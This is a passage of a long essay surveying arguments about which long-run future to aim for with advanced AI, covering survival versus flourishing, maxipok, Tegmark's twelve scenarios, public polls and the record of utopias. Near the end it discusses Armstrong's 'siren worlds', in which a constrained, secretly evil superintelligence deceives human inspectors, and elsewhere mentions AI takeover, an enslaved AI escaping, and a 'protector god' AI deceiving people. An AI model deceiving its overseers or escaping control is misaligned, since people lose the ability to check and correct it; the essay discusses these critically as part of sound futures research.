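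Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* raises a more general challenge by denying that a theorist can work out the best future from outside. It draws on John Stuart Mill's idea of "experiments in living", in which a free society learns over time which ways of life are worth having. On this account, variety matters because it is how people discover what is valuable. Any formula that ranks futures has to assume what people will learn, and the people who could confirm those assumptions haven't been born. The institute does accept that some futures are much better than others.

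This objection is strong against anyone who claims to have the right formula, but weaker against *No Easy Eutopia*, which considers many formulas without endorsing any. In the introduction to the same series, MacAskill writes that we should act as though "we have almost no idea" what the best feasible futures would look like. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, since a society that must discover what is good through long experiment is unlikely to start near the best possible future.

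A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* accepts that near-best futures are rare but objects to aiming for them. The essay compares eutopia to an island an expedition is trying to reach. The participant instead compares society to a ship already drifting through better and worse regions of the sea, and would improve the ship so that it moves reliably towards better water. The ship might settle in a region that is very good and fairly easy to reach without finding the island. On the essay's own analysis, an expedition that sails for the island will probably miss it too, and may gain nothing from the attempt. Even on fussy views, a dependable gain partway up the scale can be worth more than a small chance of perfection.

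People can still hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, as Forethought observes, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. The share of mostly-great futures in the argument above rests on the assumption that nobody seriously tries to find the best one. If people came to agree after reflection, or divided resources so that those holding each moral view got most of what they wanted, the chance of a mostly-great future could be much higher. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill once put the expected value of a surviving future at less than 1 per cent of what it could be, and later revised his view in light of such arguments. The series uses an illustrative figure of 10 per cent.

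## The view that preventing catastrophe is enough

Many people who care about the long run would prevent catastrophes and leave every further choice to later generations. Even if near-best futures are rare, it doesn't follow that anyone should start choosing among futures now.

There are good reasons to hold this view. Nearly everyone wants to stay alive, so rival governments can cooperate to stop an engineered plague without agreeing on what a good society is. Survivors can correct their mistakes, and later generations will probably know more than we do and have more capable AI to help them. Past attempts to describe an ideal society are also discouraging. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) rejects the view that preventing catastrophe is enough but concedes that many utopias, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, look dystopian to us now.

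### Maximising the chance of an "OK outcome"

Bostrom turned the view into a rule of thumb called *maxipok*, under which people pursuing the good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He had argued earlier that utilitarians who want to maximise total wellbeing should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

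Under Maxipok, some OK outcomes can be better than others, but trying to get a better one is rarely the best use of effort. This could be true if futures divide sharply into disasters and very good outcomes, since there would be little left to improve after avoiding disaster. It could also be true if the effects of anything short of a catastrophe fade with time.

In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi examine both reasons and reject them. They begin with an imaginary case in which following maxipok leads to the worse choice. Small terrorist groups can make bioweapons that would kill everyone, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. A world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to 0, but it would also make humanity permanently less diverse and more tightly controlled, lowering the value of civilisation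 by 5 per cent at all later times. Governments following maxipok would form it. But if survival without it is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 if they refuse and 0.95 if they accept.

MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of any action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people avoid it. An action that changes these to P′ and K′ changes expected value by

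(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K)

They call the first term the action's *existential impact* and the second its *trajectory impact*. For the world government, the existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05, so the total is −0.04. Under Maxipok, only the gain of 0.01 counts.

One invented case can't refute a rule of thumb, which only has to work better than the alternatives. Trajectory impacts are hard to estimate, and trying to include them might lead to worse decisions than ignoring them. MacAskill and Assadi therefore argue against a stricter version of maxipok, which holds that in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For example, it might hold that any action with at least 90 per cent of the greatest possible overall impact also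 has at least 88 per cent of the greatest possible existential impact. Refuting this claim would show that maxipok can miss important opportunities, but people would still need a better rule to replace it.

### Whether futures divide sharply

The strict version of maxipok would be roughly correct if nearly all futures fell into two clusters, one worth almost nothing and one worth a great deal, and no action could produce anything in between. Forethought calls this assumption *Dichotomy*. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", and less useful if they vary continuously. He also suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would move ever closer to the best course.

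Perhaps any civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value would go on to achieve 90 per cent. MacAskill and Assadi compare this suggestion to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape.

Growing wealth is one reason to expect this. Suppose that a person gets 100 × ln(x) units of satisfaction from spending x on themselves and only 0.001 × y from spending y on doing good. They will spend the first 100,000 on themselves, because up to that point another unit spent on themselves brings more satisfaction than another unit spent on doing good. They will spend the rest on doing good. With a fortune of 10 billion, even this rather selfish person would spend 99.999 per cent of it on doing good.

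But some selfish wants may never level off. People might want to live as long as physically possible, or to collect star systems as a hobby. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. People who spend their fortunes on moral goals may have mistaken moral beliefs, and might build endless temples to a favoured god. An immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid any argument that might change their mind.

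Futures would also form two clusters if the value of the future had a low ceiling that almost any decent civilisation would approach. MacAskill and Assadi reply that the ceiling would have to be low enough for most futures in which civilisation survives to come near it, but high enough that the world isn't near it already, since otherwise there would be no huge future gain to protect. And if there is no limit to how bad things can get, bad futures could be spread across a wide range of negative values rather than cluster.

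A third route to Dichotomy assumes that the best use of resources, which MacAskill and Assadi call "valorium", is thousands of times better than almost any other. A civilisation would then achieve enormous value if it produced valorium and comparatively little if it didn't. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this assumption, and the evidence is mixed. The perceived strength of light, sound and weight rises roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, which suggests that pleasure might level off too. But even if pleasure levels off within each kind of experience, some kinds could still be far better than others. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, yet holding one baby may be many times better than eating ice cream. In informal polls, people generally refused an even gamble between death and an indefinitely long life of the best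 possible experiences, which suggests that they don't think those experiences are so much better than ordinary life.

Even if the valorium hypothesis were true, it would not help people who want to avoid choosing which long-run future to aim for. Almost every pleasant future would be in the worthless cluster, so preventing an existential catastrophe would mean finding out what valorium is and persuading people to produce it.

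MacAskill and Assadi also give two arguments against Dichotomy in general. One is that different groups may divide the future's resources. If a third of the galaxies went to people who used them in the best way and the rest to people who achieved very little, the future would have about a third of its possible value, and changing the shares would change that value smoothly. A defender of maxipok might answer that with thousands of groups, good and bad luck would average out, so most surviving futures would have a similar value that nobody could change much. This is plausible if the groups differ independently, but a law on the treatment of digital minds that applied to all of them would still change the average.

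The other argument is that someone unsure whether futures fall into two clusters should average over both possibilities, and the resulting distribution will include plenty of middling futures. The two-cluster view could still dominate if far more were at stake under it. But anyone who reasons this way also has to consider hypotheses on which the best use of resources is a hundred thousand or ten billion times better than the rest, and the most extreme of these would soon outweigh all the others.

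A weaker version of Dichotomy seems more defensible. Perhaps most permanent departures from the best path destroy more than 90% of the possible value and so count as existential catastrophes. Maxipok would then cover most of what matters. But some of these catastrophes would be peaceful and popular decisions, like Stein-Perlman's Earthly Utopia, and nobody could prevent them without some idea of which decisions to avoid.

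### Whether only catastrophes last

The other claim supporting maxipok is that even world wars, global dictatorships and moral revolutions will eventually stop making a difference. This is true only if lock-in is unlikely, and MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

They also point out that the claim supports a narrower rule than maxipok. If only the extinction of civilisation has permanent effects, people should maximise the chance that some civilisation of human origin survives. A tyranny would no longer be an existential catastrophe, because it would eventually end. AI systems that killed every human would be a civilisation of human origin, so preventing AI takeover would no longer be a priority on these grounds, which few supporters of maxipok would welcome.

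MacAskill and Assadi propose replacing maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. These include decisions about the rights of digital beings and the division of outer space, as well as extinction risks.

### Solving the next problem

People can also decline to choose a destination without relying on maxipok. The philosopher Karl Popper recommended "piecemeal engineering", and the futurist Kevin Kelly has a similar idea called "protopianism". In both, society solves its most urgent problem and then moves on to the next, without a grand plan. This approach does more than prevent catastrophe, since poverty and disease are urgent too. It also assumes little about what anyone knows, and people can usually reverse a small reform that goes wrong.

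MacAskill compares protopianism to a hill-climbing algorithm, which always steps upwards without searching for the highest hill. He sees a lot in protopianism's favour but thinks it can't guide society through the arrival of superintelligence, when many huge problems will come at once. People would have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. A rule of solving the most urgent problem doesn't settle that choice, and may favour quick gains over long-run ones.

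A commenter called Simon asks when MacAskill's approach, which is to put society in a good position to choose later, would recommend anything different from protopianism. Protopians also want wealth, knowledge and safety. One case may be a temporary ban on claiming other star systems, which MacAskill and Assadi suggest elsewhere. Nobody is suffering from the lack of such a ban, so it would rank low on any list of urgent problems. But if the first claims turned out to be permanent, nobody could correct them later by small steps, as protopianism requires.

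### Leaving the choice to markets

Simon also argues that markets may be the best way to reach a good future, because nobody has to define that future in advance. Governments would prevent any one superintelligence from dominating the market and would tax activities that harm third parties. Simon cites the fundamental theorems of welfare economics and says that markets maximise social welfare when there are no market failures.

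The philosopher Toby Ord replies that the theorems don't show this, although many people think they do. According to the first theorem, an ideal competitive market reaches a *Pareto-efficient* outcome, in which nobody can become better off without making somebody else worse off. Such an outcome can be terrible, as in Ord's example of a world that is great for one person and miserable for 8 billion.

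Suppose ten people have 100 loaves between them and each would like more bread. One owns 91 loaves and the other nine own one each. This is efficient, because the only way to feed the hungry is to take bread from the rich person. Giving everyone ten loaves would also be efficient, and the first theorem gives no reason to prefer either arrangement.

Under the second theorem, markets can reach any efficient outcome, including the best one, if the right transfers take place first. In this example, someone has to transfer 81 loaves, which leaves nothing to trade. As Ord says, the transfer often makes most of the change needed to reach the desired outcome.

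Simon accepts that redistribution is essential and restates the proposal as markets combined with taxes and transfers. Existing institutions do this and might keep working as the economy grows, so Simon would start with them before inventing new ones. Starting there is reasonable, but whoever sets the transfers is still choosing among efficient futures. Governments must also decide whose harms to tax and who can own property. A digital mind that is somebody's property can't spend money on what it wants, and neither can people who haven't been born.

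### The arithmetic of survival and flourishing

The main quantitative argument against stopping at survival comes from Forethought's *Better Futures* series, which treats the expected value of the future as a product:

value ≈ S × F

S, or *Surviving*, is the probability of avoiding catastrophe this century. F, or *Flourishing*, is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

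Suppose that the chance of survival (S) is 80 per cent and that surviving futures are on average 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one (F). The expected value of the future is then 8 per cent of the best feasible value. Making survival certain would raise this to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

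Perfect flourishing adds S × (1 − F), and perfect survival adds (1 − S) × F. The ratio varies widely with S and F. The first four rows below use Forethought's pairs of values, and the last two show how the result can reverse.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfect survival (points) | Gain from perfect flourishing (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 | 98.01 | 9,801 |
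| 95% | 5% | 0.25 | 90.25 | 361 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 | 72 | 36 |
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 | 32.5 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 90% | 18 | 8 | 0.44 |
| 5% | 10% | 9.5 | 4.5 | 0.47 |

The ratio is above 1 whenever S is larger than F. An easygoing liberal who puts F at 90 per cent should therefore care more about survival, and so should someone who thinks humanity has only a 5 per cent chance of surviving. MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, concedes that the argument fails if catastrophe is very likely. With F at 10 per cent, though, it fails only if the chance of catastrophe is above 90 per cent.

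MacAskill cites two estimates of the risk of extinction, 4 per cent from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1 per cent from a survey of "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions. Ord puts the risk of any existential catastrophe this century at 16 per cent. Seth Herd, a commenter who works on AI alignment, thinks these forecasters have spent too little time on the problem, and says that people who study it longer become more pessimistic. Another commenter, Arepo, replies that this could be a selection effect, since people who reject the arguments for doom have little reason to stay in the field or publicise their views.

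There is no comparable set of forecasts for flourishing. MacAskill describes a figure below 10 per cent as close to his own view, a judgement based on two arguments from the series: that great futures are a narrow target and that people are unlikely to home in on it. In the toy model of five independent factors, the ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. The average future is worth about a fifteenth of the best one, which gives a ratio of 56 if the chance of survival is 80 per cent. If no factor can fall below one half, the ratio drops to 8.

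### The worlds that need saving

Survival may be less valuable still, because a world that would have been destroyed without someone's help is probably badly run in other ways, so its future may be worse than average. MacAskill's *Supplement* (2026), written with Phil Trammell, illustrates this with two equally likely worlds. The well-run world has a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and a Flourishing of 19 per cent. The badly run one has a 38 per cent risk and a Flourishing of 1 per cent. The averages are 20 per cent and 10 per cent, much as before. But 95 per cent of the catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so a future saved from catastrophe has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.9 per cent. Removing all the risk would then add about 0.4 points rather than 2.

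The commenter Larks doubts that dangerous worlds are worse. Larks argues that competition between companies and countries makes AI more dangerous but has also driven much of human progress, while a world under one all-powerful government might be safer and less worth living in. MacAskill agrees about the history but finds it "at best very murky" whether the benefits would continue after superintelligence, and says he is torn between centralised and decentralised futures. The numbers for the two worlds are invented, so without evidence that risk and bad government are correlated, the fivefold reduction is only an illustration.

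### What effort can achieve

Nobody can make either survival or flourishing perfect, so the practical question is how much good an extra year of work or an extra million dollars would do. MacAskill and Trammell think failures of flourishing are about 100 times as large a problem as failures of survival. They also guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected but 10 to 100 times harder to improve, so these two factors roughly cancel. Taken literally, these estimates would make work on flourishing about 100 times more valuable, but MacAskill and Trammell conclude much more cautiously that it is "at least in the same ballpark" as work on survival.

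The claim about neglect is based on people's self-interest. The US government values preventing one death at around $10 million, so by that measure Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Governments may spend more on survival as the dangers become obvious, but very few people would pay to prevent a subtle moral mistake thousands of years from now.

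Rohin Shah, another commenter on MacAskill's post, doubts that self-interest will do so much to prevent catastrophe. People often fail to protect themselves when it takes foresight, and they spend more on local sports teams than on research into ageing, which kills most of them. A group can also take risks that few of its members want, because a company that holds back may lose to one that doesn't. So survival could remain badly neglected even though almost everyone wants it.

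MacAskill and Trammell regard tractability, or how much progress extra effort would bring, as the weakest part of their case. One company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, but rights for digital minds and rules for dividing up outer space need new laws, perhaps international ones, and some people would oppose them out of self-interest. Much of this work might also come too early to be useful, since the hardest decisions about space will arise later, when AI can do far more of the thinking.

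Their main reason for hope is that AI safety looked just as intractable a decade ago, when almost nobody could work on it or fund it. Research and new organisations changed that. They suggest starting with small versions of the later problems, such as who may mine asteroids and what values today's AI systems should have.

Lack of time may be the strongest practical argument for working on survival first. The fields of AI safety and governance took years to develop, and superintelligence could arrive before a new field had produced anything useful. MacAskill and Trammell accept that their proposals look better if human-level general AI is at least three years away. Forethought grants that special obligations to people alive today generally favour preventing near-term catastrophes. Both points are good reasons for most people to work on survival now, but they don't show that others should ignore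 decisions that could become permanent during the same few years.

JackM, another commenter on MacAskill's post, argues that promoting flourishing is more reliably good than promoting survival, since a surviving civilisation might produce more suffering than happiness. Ben West replies that preventing extinction often seems more reliable in practice, because attempts to improve the future can easily backfire. For example, legal rights for digital minds might protect them from abuse but take power away from humans. JackM answers that many people would still consider a world full of happy digital beings to be flourishing.

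On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called jackva questions whether comparing survival with flourishing is useful. Few projects predictably help only one. Preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, for example, would both remove a possible catastrophe and leave more people with a say in what comes next. A public debate about trading extinction risk against other benefits may also alienate possible allies.

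## The view that we should name the destination now

Some people think we should say now, in some detail, what kind of world we want advanced AI to bring about, and build towards it. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a forum post that reviews such proposals, gives the main reason. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do anything people can.) If people can describe a good outcome, they can reason backwards from it to the decisions and institutions that might produce it. The goal of avoiding catastrophe gives them much less guidance, because an enormous range of futures would meet it.

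The choice of destination can also change what people do today. Someone who never wants superintelligence has to limit its development before anyone builds it. Someone who would hand the future to AI successors needs a way to tell whether those successors are conscious. Someone who wants to abolish suffering might spend more on genetics than on limiting AI or studying whether it is conscious.

In the TED talk *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark also argues that learning from mistakes is a poor strategy for technologies as powerful as AGI, because there may be no second attempt. With fire and cars, people added safeguards such as the fire extinguisher and the seat belt later.

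A named goal may also motivate people. *Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018) reports three studies in which people who had just imagined an ideal society had stronger intentions to criticise and change their own. The effect seemed to come from picturing the ideal first and then comparing the present with it.

But whether an ideal future motivates people depends on which one they imagine. For *Greens or space invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues asked some people to imagine an ecologically friendly city with just enough for everyone, and others to imagine a high-tech city of abundance. People who liked the green city tended to become more willing to work for social change. The high-tech city did little to motivate even the people who liked it. The researchers suggest that people expect advanced technology to arrive anyway and don't see themselves helping to develop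 it. Since most proposed destinations for AI resemble the high-tech city, they may do little to motivate the general public. They could still motivate engineers and officials, who can see how their own work would help.

### What company leaders leave out

Many well-known descriptions of a good future with AI come from the people building it. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk typically talk about curing diseases, solving energy, improving education and letting people work less. The investor Marc Andreessen sees AI as a source of growth. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), which compares several visions of AI, describes the future he envisions as bright, provided AI is not regulated.

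Almost everyone wants the cures, but a dictatorship could provide them as well as a democracy. These visions leave largely open who would govern and who would own the machines. People would still compete for status amid abundance. According to the forum post, AI is also unlikely to cure cancer and leave everything else alone for long, because somebody would push the technology further.

AI executives often cite the Culture novels, in which Iain M. Banks does answer these questions. Superintelligent machines run the Culture, and its citizens have almost no use for money. Executives have a respectable reason to be less specific, since few people want a company to decide how the world is governed. But if nobody discusses ownership, the present owners are likely to keep what they have.

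### A world with the most welfare

Total utilitarians would choose the future with the largest possible sum of wellbeing, whoever has it. They think nothing else is good for its own sake, so any other use of resources is justified only by the wellbeing it supports. Someone confident of this has little reason to wait for centuries of debate before choosing a destination.

However, the sentence gives a standard for judging worlds, which isn't enough to build one. A utilitarian still has to find out what wellbeing is and which arrangement of matter produces the most of it.

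The philosopher David Pearce has a more definite programme. He regards the metabolic pathways behind pain and depression as accidents of evolution and would re-engineer them, for instance by editing genes. One worry is that pain protects us, and people born unable to feel it often injure themselves badly. Pearce would therefore keep the warning signal but shift the whole scale of feeling upwards, leaving only "gradients of bliss". Someone who touched a hot stove would go from ecstatic to merely content, and would still pull their hand away.

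A single planet without suffering would achieve Pearce's goal, but a total utilitarian would see it as a tiny part of what was possible. Pearce's programme is also mostly about biology, so it leaves political questions open, such as whether parents could refuse the new genes.

Most people may not want the maximum of anything. Fernando and colleagues cite research by Hornsey and others in which people in several countries chose their ideal levels of qualities such as health, freedom and happiness. The answers clustered around 70 to 80 per cent on a scale from none to complete. A utilitarian can reply that popularity doesn't show what is good, but a destination that most people found excessive would be hard to reach by consent.

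### A world that humans still run

In the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues against building AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He proposes capping the computing power available for such systems and developing powerful tools that people control.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes one version of this view, in which people would have AI tutors and tools to help them think but would not build autonomous agents. The reasons go beyond safety, because on this view making our own decisions is part of what makes life go well and also helps us cope with moral uncertainty. A future in which people had handed their decisions to AI would therefore be worse even if the AI was well aligned.

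The hard part is stopping everyone else from building a superintelligence for as long as the destination is supposed to last. Strict enough enforcement might require the kind of surveillance that makes a permanent tyranny possible. Defenders can answer that advanced AI needs large amounts of specialised hardware, which is easier to monitor than people. That answer becomes weaker if the hardware gets cheaper.

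Tegmark says in the TED talk that staying low-tech is suicide "from a cosmic perspective", because an asteroid or supervolcano would eventually kill everyone. This is a good argument against giving up technology altogether, but a weaker one against Aguirre's proposal, since a civilisation with excellent tools might deflect an asteroid without a superintelligence.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is less specific about the destination. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. People can sign it whether they want superintelligence eventually or never. *Max Tegmark*, an online index of writing connected with Tegmark, lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the first signatories,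 along with the media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Such a broad coalition is some evidence against the idea that naming a destination helps people coordinate, since its members could agree on what to forbid without agreeing on the rest.

### A world of worthy successors

Tegmark also has colleagues who would accept an AI takeover, and even human extinction, if the AIs were worthy descendants. They compare this to parents being glad to see their children achieve what they never could themselves. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) reports that some people in the "effective accelerationism" movement, which favours rapid technological progress, already see superintelligent AI as humanity's rightful successor. They can appeal to Greaves's point that replacing humans need not be a catastrophe if the successors have whatever made humans matter.

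Tegmark asks how we would know that the AIs had adopted our best values, or that they were conscious at all. They might be "unconscious zombies" that had tricked us into treating them as people. Tegmark also thinks that those who don't want humanity to die out should have a say. Progress in the science of consciousness might resolve the doubt about whether the AIs are conscious, but it would not mean that anyone had consented.

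In a gentler version, humans keep part of the universe and their AI successors take the rest. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* calls this a "cosmic bargain" and points out that a superintelligence able to take everything would need a reason to keep it. People might want to inspect the AI's mind before trusting its promise, but if they could do that reliably, they could probably have built an aligned AI in the first place.

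Some destinations fall between keeping humans in charge and replacing them. The writer J. Sanilac's "Ultrahumanism" proposes using technology to make people healthier, longer-lived and more capable, but rejects changes that would dissolve human identity. People who hope to merge with AI, through brain implants or mind uploading, would accept much more radical changes.

### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

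Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve possible futures, which Conn (2017) summarises in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. In the table, a catastrophe is a scenario that is unacceptable on almost any moral view, and a candidate is one that somebody might reasonably choose. A disputed scenario would be a catastrophe on some common views and acceptable on others.

| Scenario | What happens | Status |
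|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences live in peace under property rights | Candidate |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploaded minds abolish property and have a guaranteed income | Candidate |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society by strict rules, and most people approve | Candidate |
| Protector god | A hidden AI makes people happier while letting them feel in control | Candidate |
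| Gatekeeper | An AI prevents any other superintelligence and otherwise interferes little, but technology stalls for ever | Disputed |
| Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and use its inventions for good or ill | Disputed |
| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who regard them as worthy heirs | Disputed |
| Reversion | People return to a pre-technological way of life | Disputed |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals | Catastrophe |
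| Conquerors | An AI gets rid of humanity | Catastrophe |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state permanently bans some AI research | Catastrophe |
| Self-destruction | Humanity kills itself before building superintelligence | Catastrophe |

The gatekeeper scenario might suit people who are happy with roughly today's technology, but it would prevent most of the value that total utilitarians hope for. The outcome of the enslaved god scenario depends on who controls the superintelligence. Tegmark worries that this power would corrupt the people who hold it, that the superintelligence might escape, and that enslaving a superior mind could be wrong in itself.

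Other people would sort the list differently. The consultancy Innovation Vista puts the zookeeper scenario among those in which friendly AI coexists peacefully with humans, although in Conn's summary the humans lament their fate.

Even the candidate futures have serious faults. In the libertarian utopia, cleverer beings might trick people into signing away their property, and those with nothing could die. Under the benevolent dictator, disease and poverty are gone and each region has its own way of life, but many people resent having no say in humanity's future. The protector god has to deceive everyone into feeling that they are in control.

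In the talk, Tegmark himself prefers an AI that shares our values, builds many kinds of society and lets people choose among them. That is closer to a framework for living with disagreement than to a single destination.

### What people say they want

*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) collected answers from the first 14,866 people to complete a questionnaire that accompanied the book. It asked whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, whether life should spread into the cosmos and which of the twelve scenarios they preferred. The talk describes the results of what appears to be the same poll. Most respondents wanted superintelligence, and they agreed most strongly about spreading life into space. They agreed much less about who or what should be in charge, and some chose machines alone. There was "total disagreement" about the role of humans.

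A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of less than one percentage point. But these people volunteered, many probably because they were already interested in AI, and a larger sample of volunteers would not correct for that.

Newer polling of the general public points towards caution. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn. Most were concerned about how companies are developing AI and did not support human-level AI until someone could prove it safe and controllable. Three-quarters wanted strong regulation, more like the oversight of medicines than self-regulation by industry. The institute campaigns on this subject, so similar results from a neutral pollster would be more persuasive. Tegmark's volunteers were a different group answering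 different questions, so the contrast with their answers doesn't show that opinion has changed since 2017.

These results concern the conditions for building advanced AI, and people who agree on those conditions could still want very different societies afterwards. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey for use in several countries, also deals with regulation. Its questionnaire tests whether respondents can pick Anthropic as the AI company from a list with Maersk, Rio Tinto and Allianz. If researchers have to check for such basic knowledge, the public's views on digital minds or the use of distant galaxies will be hard to interpret.

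There is still a case for asking people which future they want. *Call for submissions choice of futures survey questions*, a forum post, argues that a public with no stated preferences will lose its say to corporations, wealthy interest groups and technocrats. The post proposes a single survey in which people have to trade competing goals and risks against each other. That would be more informative than asking about each goal separately, since almost everyone would like both safety and abundance if they didn't have to choose between them.

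### The record of utopias

Critics can find much to object to in past descriptions of an ideal society. In Plato's *Republic*, the rulers rig a lottery to control who has children with whom. Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516) has slavery, including as the punishment for traveling without permission a second time. In Tommaso Campanella's *City of the Sun* (1602), an early utopia built around science, officials decide who should mate. H. G. Wells later imagined planned societies under a scientific elite, and Aldous Huxley and Yevgeny Zamyatin wrote dystopias based on visions of that kind.

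Plato, Campanella and Wells all tried to describe an admirable society. People who describe an ideal future today probably have moral blind spots too, and powerful AI could make theirs permanent. Attempts to build an ideal society by force have done far more harm than books describing one. Soviet collectivisation and China's Great Leap Forward both led to famines that killed millions.

The record isn't uniformly bad, though. More's Utopians work six hours a day and tolerate several religions, which would have seemed far stranger in 1516 than it does now. Abolitionists also named their destination plainly, and that helped. They specified one feature of the future and left most of the others open. Pearce's and Aguirre's goals are somewhat similar in form, although both would have enormous consequences. A total utilitarian, by contrast, would specify how every star should be used.

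Some defenders would rather risk today's moral blind spots than let a machine correct them. Bostrom has argued that an AI's ethics should improve on ours, much as ours have improved on those of slave-owning societies. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, replied that he would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out morality for itself. But the slave trade was legal and flourishing in 1700, so an AI that permanently enforced that year's morality would have been a disaster. Davis's reply works better as a warning about unpredictable machines than as an argument for making our present values permanent.

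Aiming straight at a distant goal can also be a poor way to reach it. In *Review Essay*, a discussion of the book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, kingcnut imagines a robot in a maze that only makes moves that bring it closer to the exit. The robot will get stuck in the first dead end that points the right way. Defenders of naming a destination can reply that the robot's method is at fault, since anyone with a map could plan a route backwards from the exit. But nobody has such a map for the next few decades. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* finds that most positive visions skip the transition, when AI would be advancing quickly and people might scramble for power before any stable arrangement was in place.

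### Siren worlds

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has a thought experiment about choosing whichever future looks best. A superintelligence is secretly evil, but its captors have constrained it so tightly that it can only design future worlds, show them to human inspectors and give honest instructions for creating them. The inspectors will create any world they approve of. The AI can do harm only through its choice of which worlds to show, so it designs a *siren world*, which seems irresistible to the inspectors but contains terrible suffering where they won't look. It can hide the suffering because a whole future is far too complicated to inspect fully.

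Siren worlds don't require an evil AI. They are among the possible futures whether or not anyone designs them, so a search through every possible future would find them. It would also find *marketing worlds*, which contain no deliberately hidden evil but look extremely good to inspectors. For example, a world full of puppets could constantly display happiness to an imaginary observer. It would score higher on almost any test of apparent happiness than a good world, where people don't spend their days proving that they are happy.

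The danger grows with the number of worlds examined. Suppose that one possible world in a million is acceptable and one in a trillion is a siren world. Someone who examines ten million worlds at random can expect to find about ten acceptable ones, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a siren world. If they examine a thousand trillion, they can expect to find about a thousand siren worlds. If they then choose the most attractive world, they will almost certainly pick a siren world or a marketing world.

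Armstrong therefore recommends searching fewer possible futures and accepting one that is good enough. For example, people might identify 25 important yes-or-no decisions and compare the futures they lead to. That gives about 34 million (2²⁵) combinations, few enough that a siren world is unlikely to be among them.

This advice is awkward for anyone with a fussy moral view. If only one world in a trillion is near-best, a searcher has to examine about a trillion worlds, on average, to find one. At the rates above, the chance of meeting at least one siren during that search is about 63 per cent. These numbers are invented, but with any numbers, the rarer the world someone wants, the longer they have to search and the more likely they are to be fooled.

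People who want to name a destination now can reply that they are comparing a handful of proposals, not searching through trillions of worlds, and that people wrote those proposals without a superintelligence to help make them seductive. They can add that a choice made now might be less exposed to manipulation, because later generations may choose with the help of AI systems that are much better at persuasion than anything today. But a choice made now would also be less informed, and whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether people could learn to check what their AI advisers tell them.

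## The view that we should reach a safe intermediate state and choose later

On this view, society should aim for a safe intermediate state and choose its long-run future from there. People who distrust every plan for the future can still try to put whoever eventually chooses in a better position to do so. MacAskill compares them to a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but knows that a good education will help, and to lost travellers who climb to higher ground before picking a direction.

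The argument starts from our ignorance about what is valuable. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he defended slavery, and we probably hold some beliefs that later generations will find as appalling. If a choice is hard to reverse, a mistake like that could last as long as civilisation does. People who disagree about the ideal society can still often agree that it would help to know more and to be in less danger, so they could work together on the intermediate state long before they agree on what should come after it.

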